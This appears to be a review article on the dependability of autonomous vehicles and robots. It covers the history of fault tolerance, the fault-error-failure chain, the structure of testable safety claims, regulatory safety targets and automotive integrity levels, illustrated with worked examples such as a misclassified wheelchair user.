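# Dependability of autonomous vehicles and robots: fault tolerance, software engineering and the evidence for trustworthiness

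## What dependability means and how an autonomous vehicle or robot works

A system is dependable if people have good reason to trust it. Dependability is also the name of the branch of computer engineering that studies how to build such systems and how to show that the trust is warranted. Its early subjects were spacecraft, telephone exchanges and aircraft, whose computers have to keep working after some of their parts break. Autonomous vehicles and robots have the same problem, but part of their software also learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions, and they move among people in situations that nobody can fully list in advance.

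### How the field grew

The idea of checking one computation with another is older than electronics. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), trace it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine by Dionysius Lardner. He advised giving the same calculation to independent computers, who were people at that time, and preferably having them use different methods. The first electronic machines had such poor components that engineers built two copies of a circuit and compared the outputs, or built three and took a vote.

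The term "fault tolerance" came out of the space programme. In the 1960s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was planning to send a spacecraft past Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The flight to Neptune would take 12 years, and earlier probes had lasted up to three. Engineers had maintained those probes by sending commands from Earth, but signals to and from the outer planets would take too long for that. Avižienis, who was designing the on-board computer, proposed one that would test itself and replace its own failed parts. He called it STAR, for self-testing and repairing, and built a laboratory model into which he could plug a broken part to see whether the machine recovered. A 1967 paper on the design introduced the term. NASA cancelled the spacecraft in 1971, when the space shuttle was taking up the budget, but some features of STAR went into the two Voyager probes, which still communicate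 with Earth.

Fault tolerance is only one way to make a computer trustworthy, and "reliability" already had an exact statistical meaning. Jean-Claude Laprie, of the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, therefore proposed "dependability" in 1982 as the word for the general quality, as Parhami explains in *From Defects to Failures* (1988). The field had had an international forum, Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), since October 1980. Randell, who founded the group with Laprie and others, later described the work on definitions as the longest research collaboration of his career. The main product of that work is a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which is the source of most of the vocabulary below.

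LAAS also made an early attempt to apply these concepts to robots. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004) distinguished robustness from fault tolerance, which roboticists and computer engineers had each been studying under their own names. They defined robustness as correct service despite uncertainty in the environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light, and fault tolerance as correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug. They conceded that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart in practice.

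### Dependability and its attributes

Under the field's first definition, a system is dependable if it can provide "service that can justifiably be trusted", where service means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A car that has never crashed because it has hardly driven would not qualify, since nobody yet has grounds to trust it. Avižienis and colleagues keep this definition and add a second that works as a test, by which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every real system sometimes fails, so someone has to decide what frequency and severity of failure are acceptable.

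Dependability has several attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness for correct service. A robotaxi that breaks down often but restarts within seconds has poor reliability but good availability. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, such as a corrupted map or a tampered software update. Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. Confidentiality is also an attribute where attackers are a concern.

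A car can be safe without being reliable. Suppose that a cautious car stops whenever its software cannot identify something ahead. On average, it stops needlessly once in five hours of driving, for three minutes each time, and does something catastrophic once in a million hours. If both kinds of failure occur at constant rates, the probability of driving for an hour without any failure is e^(−1/5), or about 82%, while the probability of driving for an hour without a catastrophic failure is 99.9999%. The car is ready to drive about 99% of the time (five hours out of every five hours and three minutes). It is therefore safe and available, but not reliable enough for someone who has to catch a train.

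The 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues groups correct service and harmless failures into one "safe state" and formally defines safety as a measure of how long the system stays in it. Safety is then reliability with respect to catastrophic failures only. Safety and reliability can still conflict, because a car that stops on weaker evidence will miss fewer hazards but strand more passengers. Whether a stop counts as a harmless failure also depends on where the car is, because a needless stop in the fast lane of a motorway may be catastrophic.

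### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech "fault", "error" and "failure" are near-synonyms. In dependability they name successive links of a chain:

- A **failure** is an event: the service the system delivers departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the cause, known or supposed, of an error.

A fault can lie dormant for years, like a wrong instruction in a branch of the program that has not yet run. Some input or condition then activates it and produces an error. The error may propagate as one wrong value is used to calculate the next, and if it reaches the boundary between the system and its users, the system fails. Many errors never get that far, because the program overwrites the bad value or never reads it. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* adds another link,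 causation, from failure back to fault. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system around it, so the failure of a camera is a fault in the car that uses it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, which the written specification only describes. A system can therefore comply with its entire specification and still fail. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise it only after it has caused harm. This matters a great deal for learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data.

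The way a component fails affects how easily the rest of the system can respond. A silent failure produces no output, and the rest of the system can detect its absence. An erratic failure produces wrong output that may look right. (The 2004 taxonomy uses "erratic" slightly more narrowly, for output wrong in both content and timing.) Erratic failures are harder to handle because the system has to judge whether the output is wrong before it can respond.

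Engineers often protect a system with redundant components, which works only if the components do not all fail together. A common-cause failure occurs when one problem, such as a power surge or a design mistake copied into every unit, makes several components fail at once. If they also fail in the same way, comparing their outputs will not reveal the fault.

### The four means

Avižienis and colleagues sort the ways engineers deal with faults into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system through design rules, strongly typed programming languages and disciplined development. Fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present, usually by detecting an error and recovering from it. Fault removal finds and corrects faults through testing, analysis or proof before release and through maintenance afterwards. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they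 will cause trouble and what the consequences will be.

None of these means is enough on its own. Prevention is imperfect, so some faults have to be removed. Removal misses some faults and can introduce others, so the system has to tolerate those that remain, and the mechanisms for tolerating faults may contain design faults too. Prevention and tolerance provide the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting provide the reasons to believe in that ability, as the word "justifiably" in the definition requires.

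The 2004 paper acknowledged that those reasons could be weak. It listed safety with respect to accidental development faults among the properties that engineers then considered infeasible to evaluate, or whose evaluation gave no significant result, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory. Assessors graded the development process instead. A gap in a training set is most naturally read as an accidental development fault.

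### From sensor to actuator

Most automated vehicles process information in a sequence of stages, each consuming the output of the one before.

| Stage | What it does | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) measure the surroundings; satellite positioning and motion sensors measure the vehicle's own movement | No |
| Perception | Turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and locates the vehicle on its map | Largely; object detection almost always |
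| Prediction | Estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds | Usually |
| Planning | Chooses a route, a manoeuvre and an exact path with speeds | In part; many designs mix learned proposals with hand-written rules |
| Control and actuators | Turn the path into steering, braking and drive commands and carry them out | Rarely |

Some developers replace the middle stages with a single network that maps sensor data directly to a path. Whether that helps or hurts dependability is disputed. Gashi's *Session 3 summary* records a lively discussion at the working group's 2026 meeting about whether an architecture of separable parts or an end-to-end one gives more confidence. One advantage of separable parts for an assessor is that an engineer can read the object list between perception and prediction and see that a pedestrian is missing. In a single network, the same error may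 exist only as a pattern of numbers that no one knows how to interpret.

Robots that do more than drive commonly have a layered structure on top of this, usually with the three layers that Lussier and colleagues describe. A decisional layer plans how to reach the robot's objectives, an executive layer breaks each plan into elementary actions and reacts when one fails, and a functional layer runs the sensors and motors in real time. Learning was optional in their 2004 definition of autonomy, as a way to improve the models that other functions used, but learned components have since become central to these systems. Lussier and colleagues also observed that some planning methods guarantee sound conclusions, given their assumptions, while neural networks do not.

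How much the machine must handle alone depends on its level of automation. The engineering society SAE International defines six levels. At level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the human must keep watching the road. At level 3 the system also watches the road, but a human must take over when prompted. At level 4 no human needs to take over, but there are limits on where and when the system can drive. Level 5 removes those limits, so the system can drive anywhere a human could.

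Levels 1 to 4 apply only inside an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. One robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city below 70 km/h, without snow. When a level 4 vehicle leaves its ODD or loses a component it needs, it has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for dependability. Up to level 3, the designer can make a human the final fallback, even though that person may be slow or distracted. From level 4, the vehicle must reach safety using the components that still work, so its designers use redundant architectures.

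### One chain, walked twice

A level 4 car approaches a crossing, and 20 metres ahead someone is moving off the kerb.

In the first version, perception has detected the pedestrian correctly and stored the distance in memory as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower then strikes the chip and flips one bit. The strike is an external, natural fault, and the wrong stored value is the error. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Flipping the last bit shifts the pedestrian by about two thousandths of a millimetre, which has no effect. Flipping one particular bit of the exponent turns 20 metres into 320. If the planner reads that number before the next measurement overwrites it, perception has failed erratically, since 320 metres is an ordinary distance. This failure is an external fault for the planner, which does not brake in response to a pedestrian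 320 metres away. If the error lasts long enough, the car fails to give way.

Engineers know how to stop this chain of events at almost every step. Error-correcting memory repairs the flipped bit. Comparing the computer's output with that of a second, identical computer will reveal the error, because one particle is very unlikely to upset both in the same way. A simple check can reject a reading that places a pedestrian 300 metres from where the previous reading did. Engineers can also measure how often bits flip by exposing chips to a particle beam.

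In the second version, the memory is sound and the person is in a wheelchair. The detector's training images included nobody in a wheelchair, so it labels the person as street furniture. The fault dates from the selection of the training data, perhaps a year earlier, and lies dormant until a wheelchair user appears and activates it. The object list then contains an error. Prediction treats the person as a fixed object and forecasts no movement, so planning produces a path through the place where the person will be in two seconds, and the brakes and steering follow it correctly.

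Much of this is already familiar from work on dependability. The 2001 report gives a closely parallel example in which a specifier forgets to describe a function, the finished system lacks it, and nobody notices until an input requires it. Duplicating the detector would not help, because the detector will make the same mistake whenever the recording is replayed, and so will an identical copy. The two are therefore open to a common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues say that identical channels are not enough against reproducible development faults, and that the channels then need separate designs.

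Other features fit less well. Reviewers can read a written specification and ask what it omits, but the nearest thing the detector has to a specification is a very large set of images, with no statement that wheelchairs are missing. There is also no wrong instruction to correct. The usual remedy is to add images and retrain, which can change how the detector responds to everything else it used to recognise. Even the distinction drawn by Lussier and colleagues fails here, because the wheelchair user is part of the environment and the gap in knowledge is part of the system. Automotive engineers call such a gap a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall that exists even though nothing is broken.

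The most awkward difference is in the failure rate. In a given radiation environment, a memory chip flips bits at the same rate on any street, but the detector's failure rate depends on who is crossing the road. With the same software in the same car, that rate is close to zero on a motorway and high outside a rehabilitation clinic.

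## Decide what a justified claim of trustworthiness must contain

A detector's failure rate depends on who is crossing the road, so a single safety figure for a car means little unless it comes with a description of the road and the people who cross it. Engineers cannot choose protections, and assessors cannot judge them, until someone writes down exactly what the developer is claiming.

### The five parts of a claim

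"This car is safe" is too vague to test, because a developer could cite a year without accidents as support but dismiss a crash as a rare exception or blame it on an unusual road. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines an assured system as one that people have good reasons to believe will never show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely, with the frequency stated as a number, such as once in a million demands. Later experience must also be highly likely to confirm the claim.

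A claim that meets this standard has five parts. The figures in this example are invented:

| Part | "This car is safe" | A testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Unstated | The car does not cause a collision that injures a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Conditions | Unstated | Driverless operation on the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow |
| Bound on failure | Unstated | At most one such collision in ten million hours of driving |
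| Confidence | Unstated | 95% |
| Assumptions | Unstated | The training images covered every kind of road user in the city; the mix of road users stays the same; nobody changes the software without a new assessment |

The claimed property must be one that an observer can check, and the word "safety" does not specify one. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop at which researchers used the word to mean never exceeding a speed limit, withstanding an attacker, and behaving in ways that people nearby can understand. They agreed that safety depends on context, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. Traffic law does not provide ready-made properties either. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to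 move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learner drivers find out what counts as cutting in from an instructor, but a test engineer needs it defined in distances and speeds.

The conditions usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), which may not be enough for a learned component. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) uses the similar term "operational domain" for the range of situations that the training data cover. The wheelchair user at the crossing was inside the car's ODD but outside the detector's operational domain. A developer who states only the ODD assumes that the two domains are the same.

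The bound and the confidence are easy to confuse. The bound concerns how often the car fails, while the confidence concerns how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose that an assessor is 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, but fears that otherwise it could be as high as 10⁻⁴. The probability of a failure in the next hour could then be as high as

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

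which is about 50 times the bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% of doubt. Making the bound ten times stricter would barely change the result, but halving the doubt would almost halve it.

A benchmark score supplies very little of what a justified claim of trustworthiness must contain. The National Academies committee contrasts an image classifier's 97.0% accuracy, reported in a 2019 paper, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times that baseline. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per image while safety targets are usually set per hour or journey, and many misclassified images would do no harm on a road. Still, the committee is right that existing machine-learning methods cannot close a gap that large on their own.

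A claim about a learned component is most vulnerable in its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that stating what a system assumes about its environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering it. According to the National Academies committee, developers cannot check some of these assumptions before deployment, including that the training data vary in all the ways new situations will. The best a developer can do is state the assumption so that experience could contradict it. If the fleet then meets a kind of road user missing from the data, the claim loses part of its support, and the developer can find this out before anyone is hurt.

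### What a scientific basis would have to supply

Filling in the five parts for one car is laborious. Doing so for autonomous machines in general, using methods that other engineers accept, would require a body of theory and practice. Several groups have described what that body should contain, relying on expert judgement rather than experiments. They disagree about whether the main thing missing is science, a shared engineering discipline or an incentive to use what engineers already know.

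In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) believe the science is missing. "Autonomics" is their name for a common foundation of concepts, methods, tools and worked examples, open to the public and controlled by the research and engineering community. They want it to address three problems: how to specify what an autonomous system should do, how to analyse its behaviour in a realistic environment, and how to combine hand-written models with machine learning.

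Even the property is hard to state for Harel and colleagues' running example, a driverless delivery vehicle in a factory yard. The owner might want it to drive carefully through a stop sign when a delivery is urgent, but the manufacturer has programmed it to always obey the law to limit liability. The researchers doubt that anyone can prescribe the right choice in advance for every such conflict. Other requirements emerge only when people watch the system run. For example, a vehicle that repeats its path too precisely will wear down the floor or the grass, which nobody would have thought to forbid.

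Watching a vehicle can also mislead. A vehicle that drives between two posts barely further apart than its own width may have misclassified one of them and gone through for the wrong reason. Harel and colleagues therefore want test equipment that reports what the vehicle perceived as well as what it did. They also argue that distance driven does not adequately measure how much of a vehicle's possible behaviour its developers have tested.

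Two of the three, Sifakis and Harel, later developed the idea of combining models with learning in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022). They argue for a hybrid design because the traditional approach cannot cope with the complexity of the environment and nobody has a rigorous way to validate a single end-to-end network. In their version, learned components perceive the world and model-based components make the decisions. Engineers can then attempt what they call relative verification, proving that the conventional parts are correct assuming that the learned parts are.

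This has a simple consequence for the bound. Let A be the event that perception breaks the assumption during an hour of driving, and F the event that the car fails. Then

P(F) ≤ P(A) + P(F | not A).

A complete proof reduces the last term to zero, apart from hardware faults, but it does not change P(A). If perception breaks the assumption once in 10,000 hours, the proof supports no bound better than about 10⁻⁴ per hour. It is still useful because the assessor can learn from it exactly what perception has to get right. Sifakis and Harel concede that someone must first define correctness for a learned component, presumably as a statement about probabilities.

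Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to gather evidence about the system as a whole. They envisage an empirical framework like those of the physical sciences, in which developers would have to explain how a simulated mile relates to a real one. They also think rigorous methods will probably never give engineers as much confidence in these systems as they have in aircraft. Unless someone finds a new way of building systems, they would accept dividing the work between people and machines. This advice is hard to apply to cars, because a level 4 car has no human to take over and they themselves call human supervision at level 3 "a very risky idea". Their argument fits better with restricting the ODD, which they say makes perception much simpler.

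Participants in the NSF workshop compared the available kinds of evidence more closely:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The property holds for every input in a defined set, such as all slight alterations of one image | Hard to scale up; needs assumptions about the environment; often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as "this is a pedestrian" |
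| Probabilistic or statistical analysis | The property holds with a stated probability | Relies on an assumed distribution of inputs; may miss rare events |
| Monitoring in operation | The system has, or has not, just broken a stated rule | The monitor has no independent access to the truth |
| Testing and simulation | The system fails in particular situations that testers have found | No formal guarantee; no adequate measure of coverage |

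Proof and statistics strengthen different parts of a claim. A proof rules out failure, but only under mathematically defined conditions. Statistical estimates can cover real streets, though they leave some failures possible and become less reliable when the streets change. Alur and colleagues add that preparing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

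Alur and colleagues mainly recommend that designers of learning algorithms, who have traditionally aimed for accuracy, address safety from the start by making it a design objective in its own right. They do not expect companies to lead this research, because safety is hard to price, so they see it as a task for universities with government funding.

The National Academies committee puts more of the blame on a gap between machine-learning researchers, who have mostly studied components in isolation, and safety engineers, who expect components that they can interpret and trace back to written requirements. The committee concludes that a new engineering discipline has to draw on both fields. One of its most practical proposals is to specify learned components by how much data they need and how that data must vary. Such a specification for a pedestrian detector could list mobility aids, and a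 reviewer might notice if they were missing. The committee also wants tests for spurious correlations, and an "outer loop" in which the system detects something new and its developers collect data and retrain it.

Members of the IFIP working group on dependability were more inclined to blame incentives. According to *The Past Shapes the Future* (IFIP WG 10.4, 2026), engineers already have most of the technical knowledge they need to build more dependable systems, but regulators and markets give them too little reason to apply it. This claim is about computing in general, and its examples are faulty forensic software and the British Post Office's Horizon system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people. It contradicts Harel, Marron and Sifakis less directly than it might seem to, because the group's plans for vehicles include much unfinished technical work.

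For 2026–2030, IFIP WG 10.4 proposes to define quantitative acceptance criteria for learned components, improve the collection of field data on incidents and remote assistance, develop comprehensive assurance cases, and recommend technologies that simplify assurance. For 2030–2040, it expects attention to shift from single vehicles to systems in which cars, service vehicles, drones and infrastructure machines work together.

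The participants also agreed that self-driving vehicles have not yet demonstrated reliable autonomous operation, even within restricted domains, although companies are starting to deploy them at scale. The specialists' judgement has the same weakness as "this car is safe", because it doesn't define "reliable" with a number. A developer who disagreed would not know what result would change the group's mind. The proposed acceptance criteria would specify the result needed.

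### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

All of these programmes leave open how far a claim may rely on learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two opposing answers, which they call the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. Dependability researchers normally treat the two words as synonyms, but here the perspectives differ in how much "credit" they give to learned components, meaning how much of the system's safety argument relies on those components behaving well.

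The dependability perspective gives them little or no credit. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Serious harm has to be very rare, so the claim needs a very low bound on failure.
2. Testing alone cannot establish such a bound, because it would take far too long.
3. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding a component well enough to believe that it contains few faults or none.
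4. Nobody understands a learned component that well, because training has spread its behaviour across millions or billions of numerical weights.
5. A strong claim about the system therefore has to rest on something simpler, a guard that checks the learned component's output and can override it.

For the understanding in the third premise, Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to show that the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment, that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the implementation satisfies the specification. Engineers must also show that anything in the implementation that nobody asked for, such as unused library code, does no harm. A learned detector has no written specification to check, and it may have learned many behaviours that nobody asked for.

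This position is most convincing where the guard can be simple. Suppose a drone is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The learned flight software can then be opaque, and its developers can retrain it every week, without weakening the argument that the drone will stay inside. Engineers have long used a similar approach for off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin, and a 2017 industry standard for unmanned aircraft endorses it.

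Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective argue that learned components can be assured through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on what the component may do. Their best argument is that no later check can correct some perception failures. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, a guard that uses the same list will allow a path through the pedestrian. Better perception would also detect hazards earlier, so the car could slow down gently instead of braking hard.

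They can also point to a way of getting strong performance from a mediocre component. The National Academies committee suggests that a component could report its uncertainty for each input, so that the system relies on it only when the uncertainty is low. Suppose a detector is wrong on 3% of images and sets aside the 10% about which it is least certain. If those images include 99.99% of its errors, its error rate on the rest is 0.03 × 0.0001 / 0.9, or about three in a million. However, this improvement depends entirely on the detector being uncertain when it is wrong. If it classifies a wheelchair user as street furniture with high confidence, this method won't catch the error.

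Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such research but do not think it amounts to assurance yet. Much of it aims at robustness, meaning that small changes in the input should not change the output. In their 2025 revision they found that methods for guaranteeing robustness worked only on relatively simple systems, and not on the object detector of a self-driving car. Their more basic objection is that robustness is different from accuracy. A detector can be robust but inaccurate if, for example, it mistakes a wheelchair user for street furniture in sunshine, shade and rain.

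Their own position faces an equally serious objection. The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a car's guard needs the positions of all other road users, which for most purposes requires learned perception. The guard then contains the same kind of opaque component that it was meant to protect against. A guard without learning might use radar to trigger emergency braking, but its detection would be so crude that it might brake for a cardboard box and would miss hazards that are not straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby admit to being torn between guards that engineers could assure but passengers might not accept, and acceptable ones that engineers cannot assure.

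They answer that the two perspectives are the ends of a spectrum, and that a real design can sit anywhere along it. A guard may use some learned perception if a simpler or different guard monitors it, as long as the last guard in the series is a conventional backup that engineers fully understand. The learned layers then receive a little credit for keeping emergencies rare. Bloomfield and Rushby want emergencies to be rare mainly so that the backup's abrupt interventions stay tolerable, but the credit can also enter the safety calculation.

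Suppose that the car as a whole may have at most 10⁻⁷ serious failures per hour, and that the backup fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies. The car meets its bound only if emergencies arise no more than once in 1,000 hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The developer must therefore claim that the learned components keep emergencies that rare. A few thousand hours of driving could support this claim, whereas showing directly that the learned components meet the 10⁻⁷ bound would take tens of millions of hours. The calculation is valid only if the backup's failure rate holds for the emergencies that the learned components cause, which may be unusually hard.

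Most of the other proposals also fall between the extremes. Sifakis and Harel are close to the dependability end on decisions, where they favour a trusted monitor that can replace an untrusted system's output, but they accept learned perception as the best technology available. The National Academies committee wants systems to meet their targets even though their learned components cannot, and also wants developers to redesign those components to keep a verified accuracy throughout their domain. Alur and colleagues emphasise building safety into training, which puts them nearer to the trustworthiness end.

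A car's place on the spectrum depends on how much a backup without learned perception can do in that car's ODD. The variety of accidents is one reason for pessimism, since a US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. But Bloomfield and Rushby mention the view that a car can do little at the last second except brake or swerve, so its backup may not need to know how the danger arose or what lies ahead. If those responses are enough, the developer of a city robotaxi could make a strong claim while giving its learned components only modest credit. Otherwise, the claim has to depend on learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the assurance of perception neglected.

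## Set the safety target and find what can violate it

The bound in a safety claim needs justification. A developer who promises at most one serious injury in ten million hours should be able to explain why they chose ten million rather than one million or one billion. Regulators have approached this in several ways, and some have avoided choosing a number. Once a target is set, engineers have to find out what could make the car miss it.

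### Where targets come from

The best-known target comes from aviation, where each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, may occur at most once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Certification authorities derived this limit from experience. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents began in the aircraft's own systems. The authorities therefore allowed new designs one system-caused accident per ten million hours (about 10⁻⁷ per hour). They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. A limit of 10⁻⁹ for a whole car would be a hundred times stricter than aviation's limit for all of an aircraft's systems together.

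The EU's rules for automated driving also contain the figure 10⁻⁷, but as a rate of deaths. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised the rules for automated parking but left the footnote unchanged.

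Comparing these figures with human driving requires a conversion, because road statistics usually count deaths per mile. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

Great Britain has about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same speed.

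| Benchmark | What it counts | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, one failure condition | Catastrophic failures | 10⁻⁹ |
| Aviation, all system failures together | Catastrophic failures | about 10⁻⁷ |
| EU footnote | Deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Human drivers, Great Britain, at 30 mph | Deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Human drivers, United States, at 30 mph | Deaths | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Average British driving thus causes slightly more deaths per hour than the EU figure allows, and average American driving causes between three and four times as many as it allows. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would cause about five deaths a year at the EU rate and 18 at the American one. An hourly target's per-mile equivalent depends on the assumed speed. At an average of 15 mph, 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, but at 60 mph it allows 0.17. A developer can therefore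 make an hourly target less strict per mile by keeping the cars in slow traffic.

The average driver is a questionable standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of those principles out for consultation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also take a competent human driver as the minimum.

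The more harm the worst driving does, the higher this standard is. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of American miles and account for half the deaths. The death rate for the other drivers is then 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average. Their rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still twice the EU figure.

The UK government put no such number in its draft. It argued that trials in Britain are too small to give statistically significant results, that safety varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision data are unreliable, and that collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Assessors would instead look for behaviours that people associate with careful and competent driving, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, using as its reference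 a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

These are good reasons not to rely on a number at authorisation, but the behavioural approach also has a gap. The UK government expects that cars which show the right behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference is reasonable for human learners, because someone who gives way to ten pedestrians in a driving test will almost certainly recognise a wheelchair user the following week. There is no such guarantee with a learned detector. The draft specifies the property in a safety claim but not the bound.

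### What a better average can hide

Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. After automated cars replace human drivers, deaths in cars fall to 20 but pedestrian deaths rise to 50. Total deaths are 30% lower, so the automated cars are safer than human drivers on average, but they kill 25% more pedestrians, who may never have chosen to ride in one. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Automation can also introduce new kinds of harm, because a gap in the training data affects every car in a fleet, while a human driver's blind spot affects only that driver.

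Regulators have partly answered this objection. The sixth British draft principle is that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That would presumably rule out the imaginary city's cars, although the draft does not define "disproportionate". Under the EU rules, a car may not prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. This provision governs what the car does when it recognises a danger to both, so a car could comply and still be worse at detecting pedestrians than at detecting lorries.

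A separate target for each group would be more direct, but evidence for it is harder to collect. If one in 500 occupied crossings has a wheelchair user on it, a developer must drive 500 times as far to observe as many encounters with wheelchair users as with pedestrians in general.

Others, including the UK government, reply that a standard stricter than "careful and competent" would delay cars that could already save lives. The government cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo that show fewer injuries overall and fewer to pedestrians and cyclists. This argument justifies accepting cars that sometimes kill, but it does little for a group whose risk goes up. Safety engineers have an older principle of reducing each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the total is already acceptable, and it deals with such groups better. For example, a developer should add images of wheelchairs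 to the training set if doing so costs little, regardless of the average risk.

### Integrity levels for a turn across a crossing

Hazard analysis connects a safety target to a design. Suppose a level 4 car turns off a main road at 25 km/h while somebody is on the pedestrian crossing at the mouth of the side street. The car should give way.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions, in which electronics or software depart from their specified behaviour. Engineers imagine that a malfunction stops the car from braking and then rate the situation on the three scales that Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe:

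| Scale | Rating for this turn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, S0 to S3 | S3 | The impact could kill a pedestrian |
| Exposure, E0 to E4 | E4 | A city car makes such a turn on almost every drive |
| Controllability, C0 to C3 | C3 | Nobody in the car can brake, and the pedestrian has little time to jump clear |

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. This turn scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so its level is D. With an attentive driver who would usually brake in time, controllability might be C2 and the level C, so removing the driver subjects the same braking function to stricter requirements.

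At level D, random hardware faults must violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). If each violation killed one person, ten goals at this limit would together reach the EU figure. Software has no corresponding limit. Engineers instead use more rigorous design, review and test methods as the level rises, on the reasonable but largely unquantified assumption that more rigour leaves fewer faults.

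An integrity level would lead engineers to protect the stored distance to the pedestrian against a flipped bit, but not to find a gap in the training images, because a detector trained without images of wheelchairs is still working as its developers built it.

### Triggering conditions

A second automotive standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, addresses hazards of that kind. It covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. In an insufficiency of specification, the specification itself is wrong, such as when it sets a detection range too short for the streets in the ODD. In a performance insufficiency, a component does not do well enough what a correct specification requires. For example, the EU rules name wheelchair users among the road users that a car must detect. A detector specification that omits them has the first kind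 of insufficiency, and a detector that misses them despite a good specification has the second.

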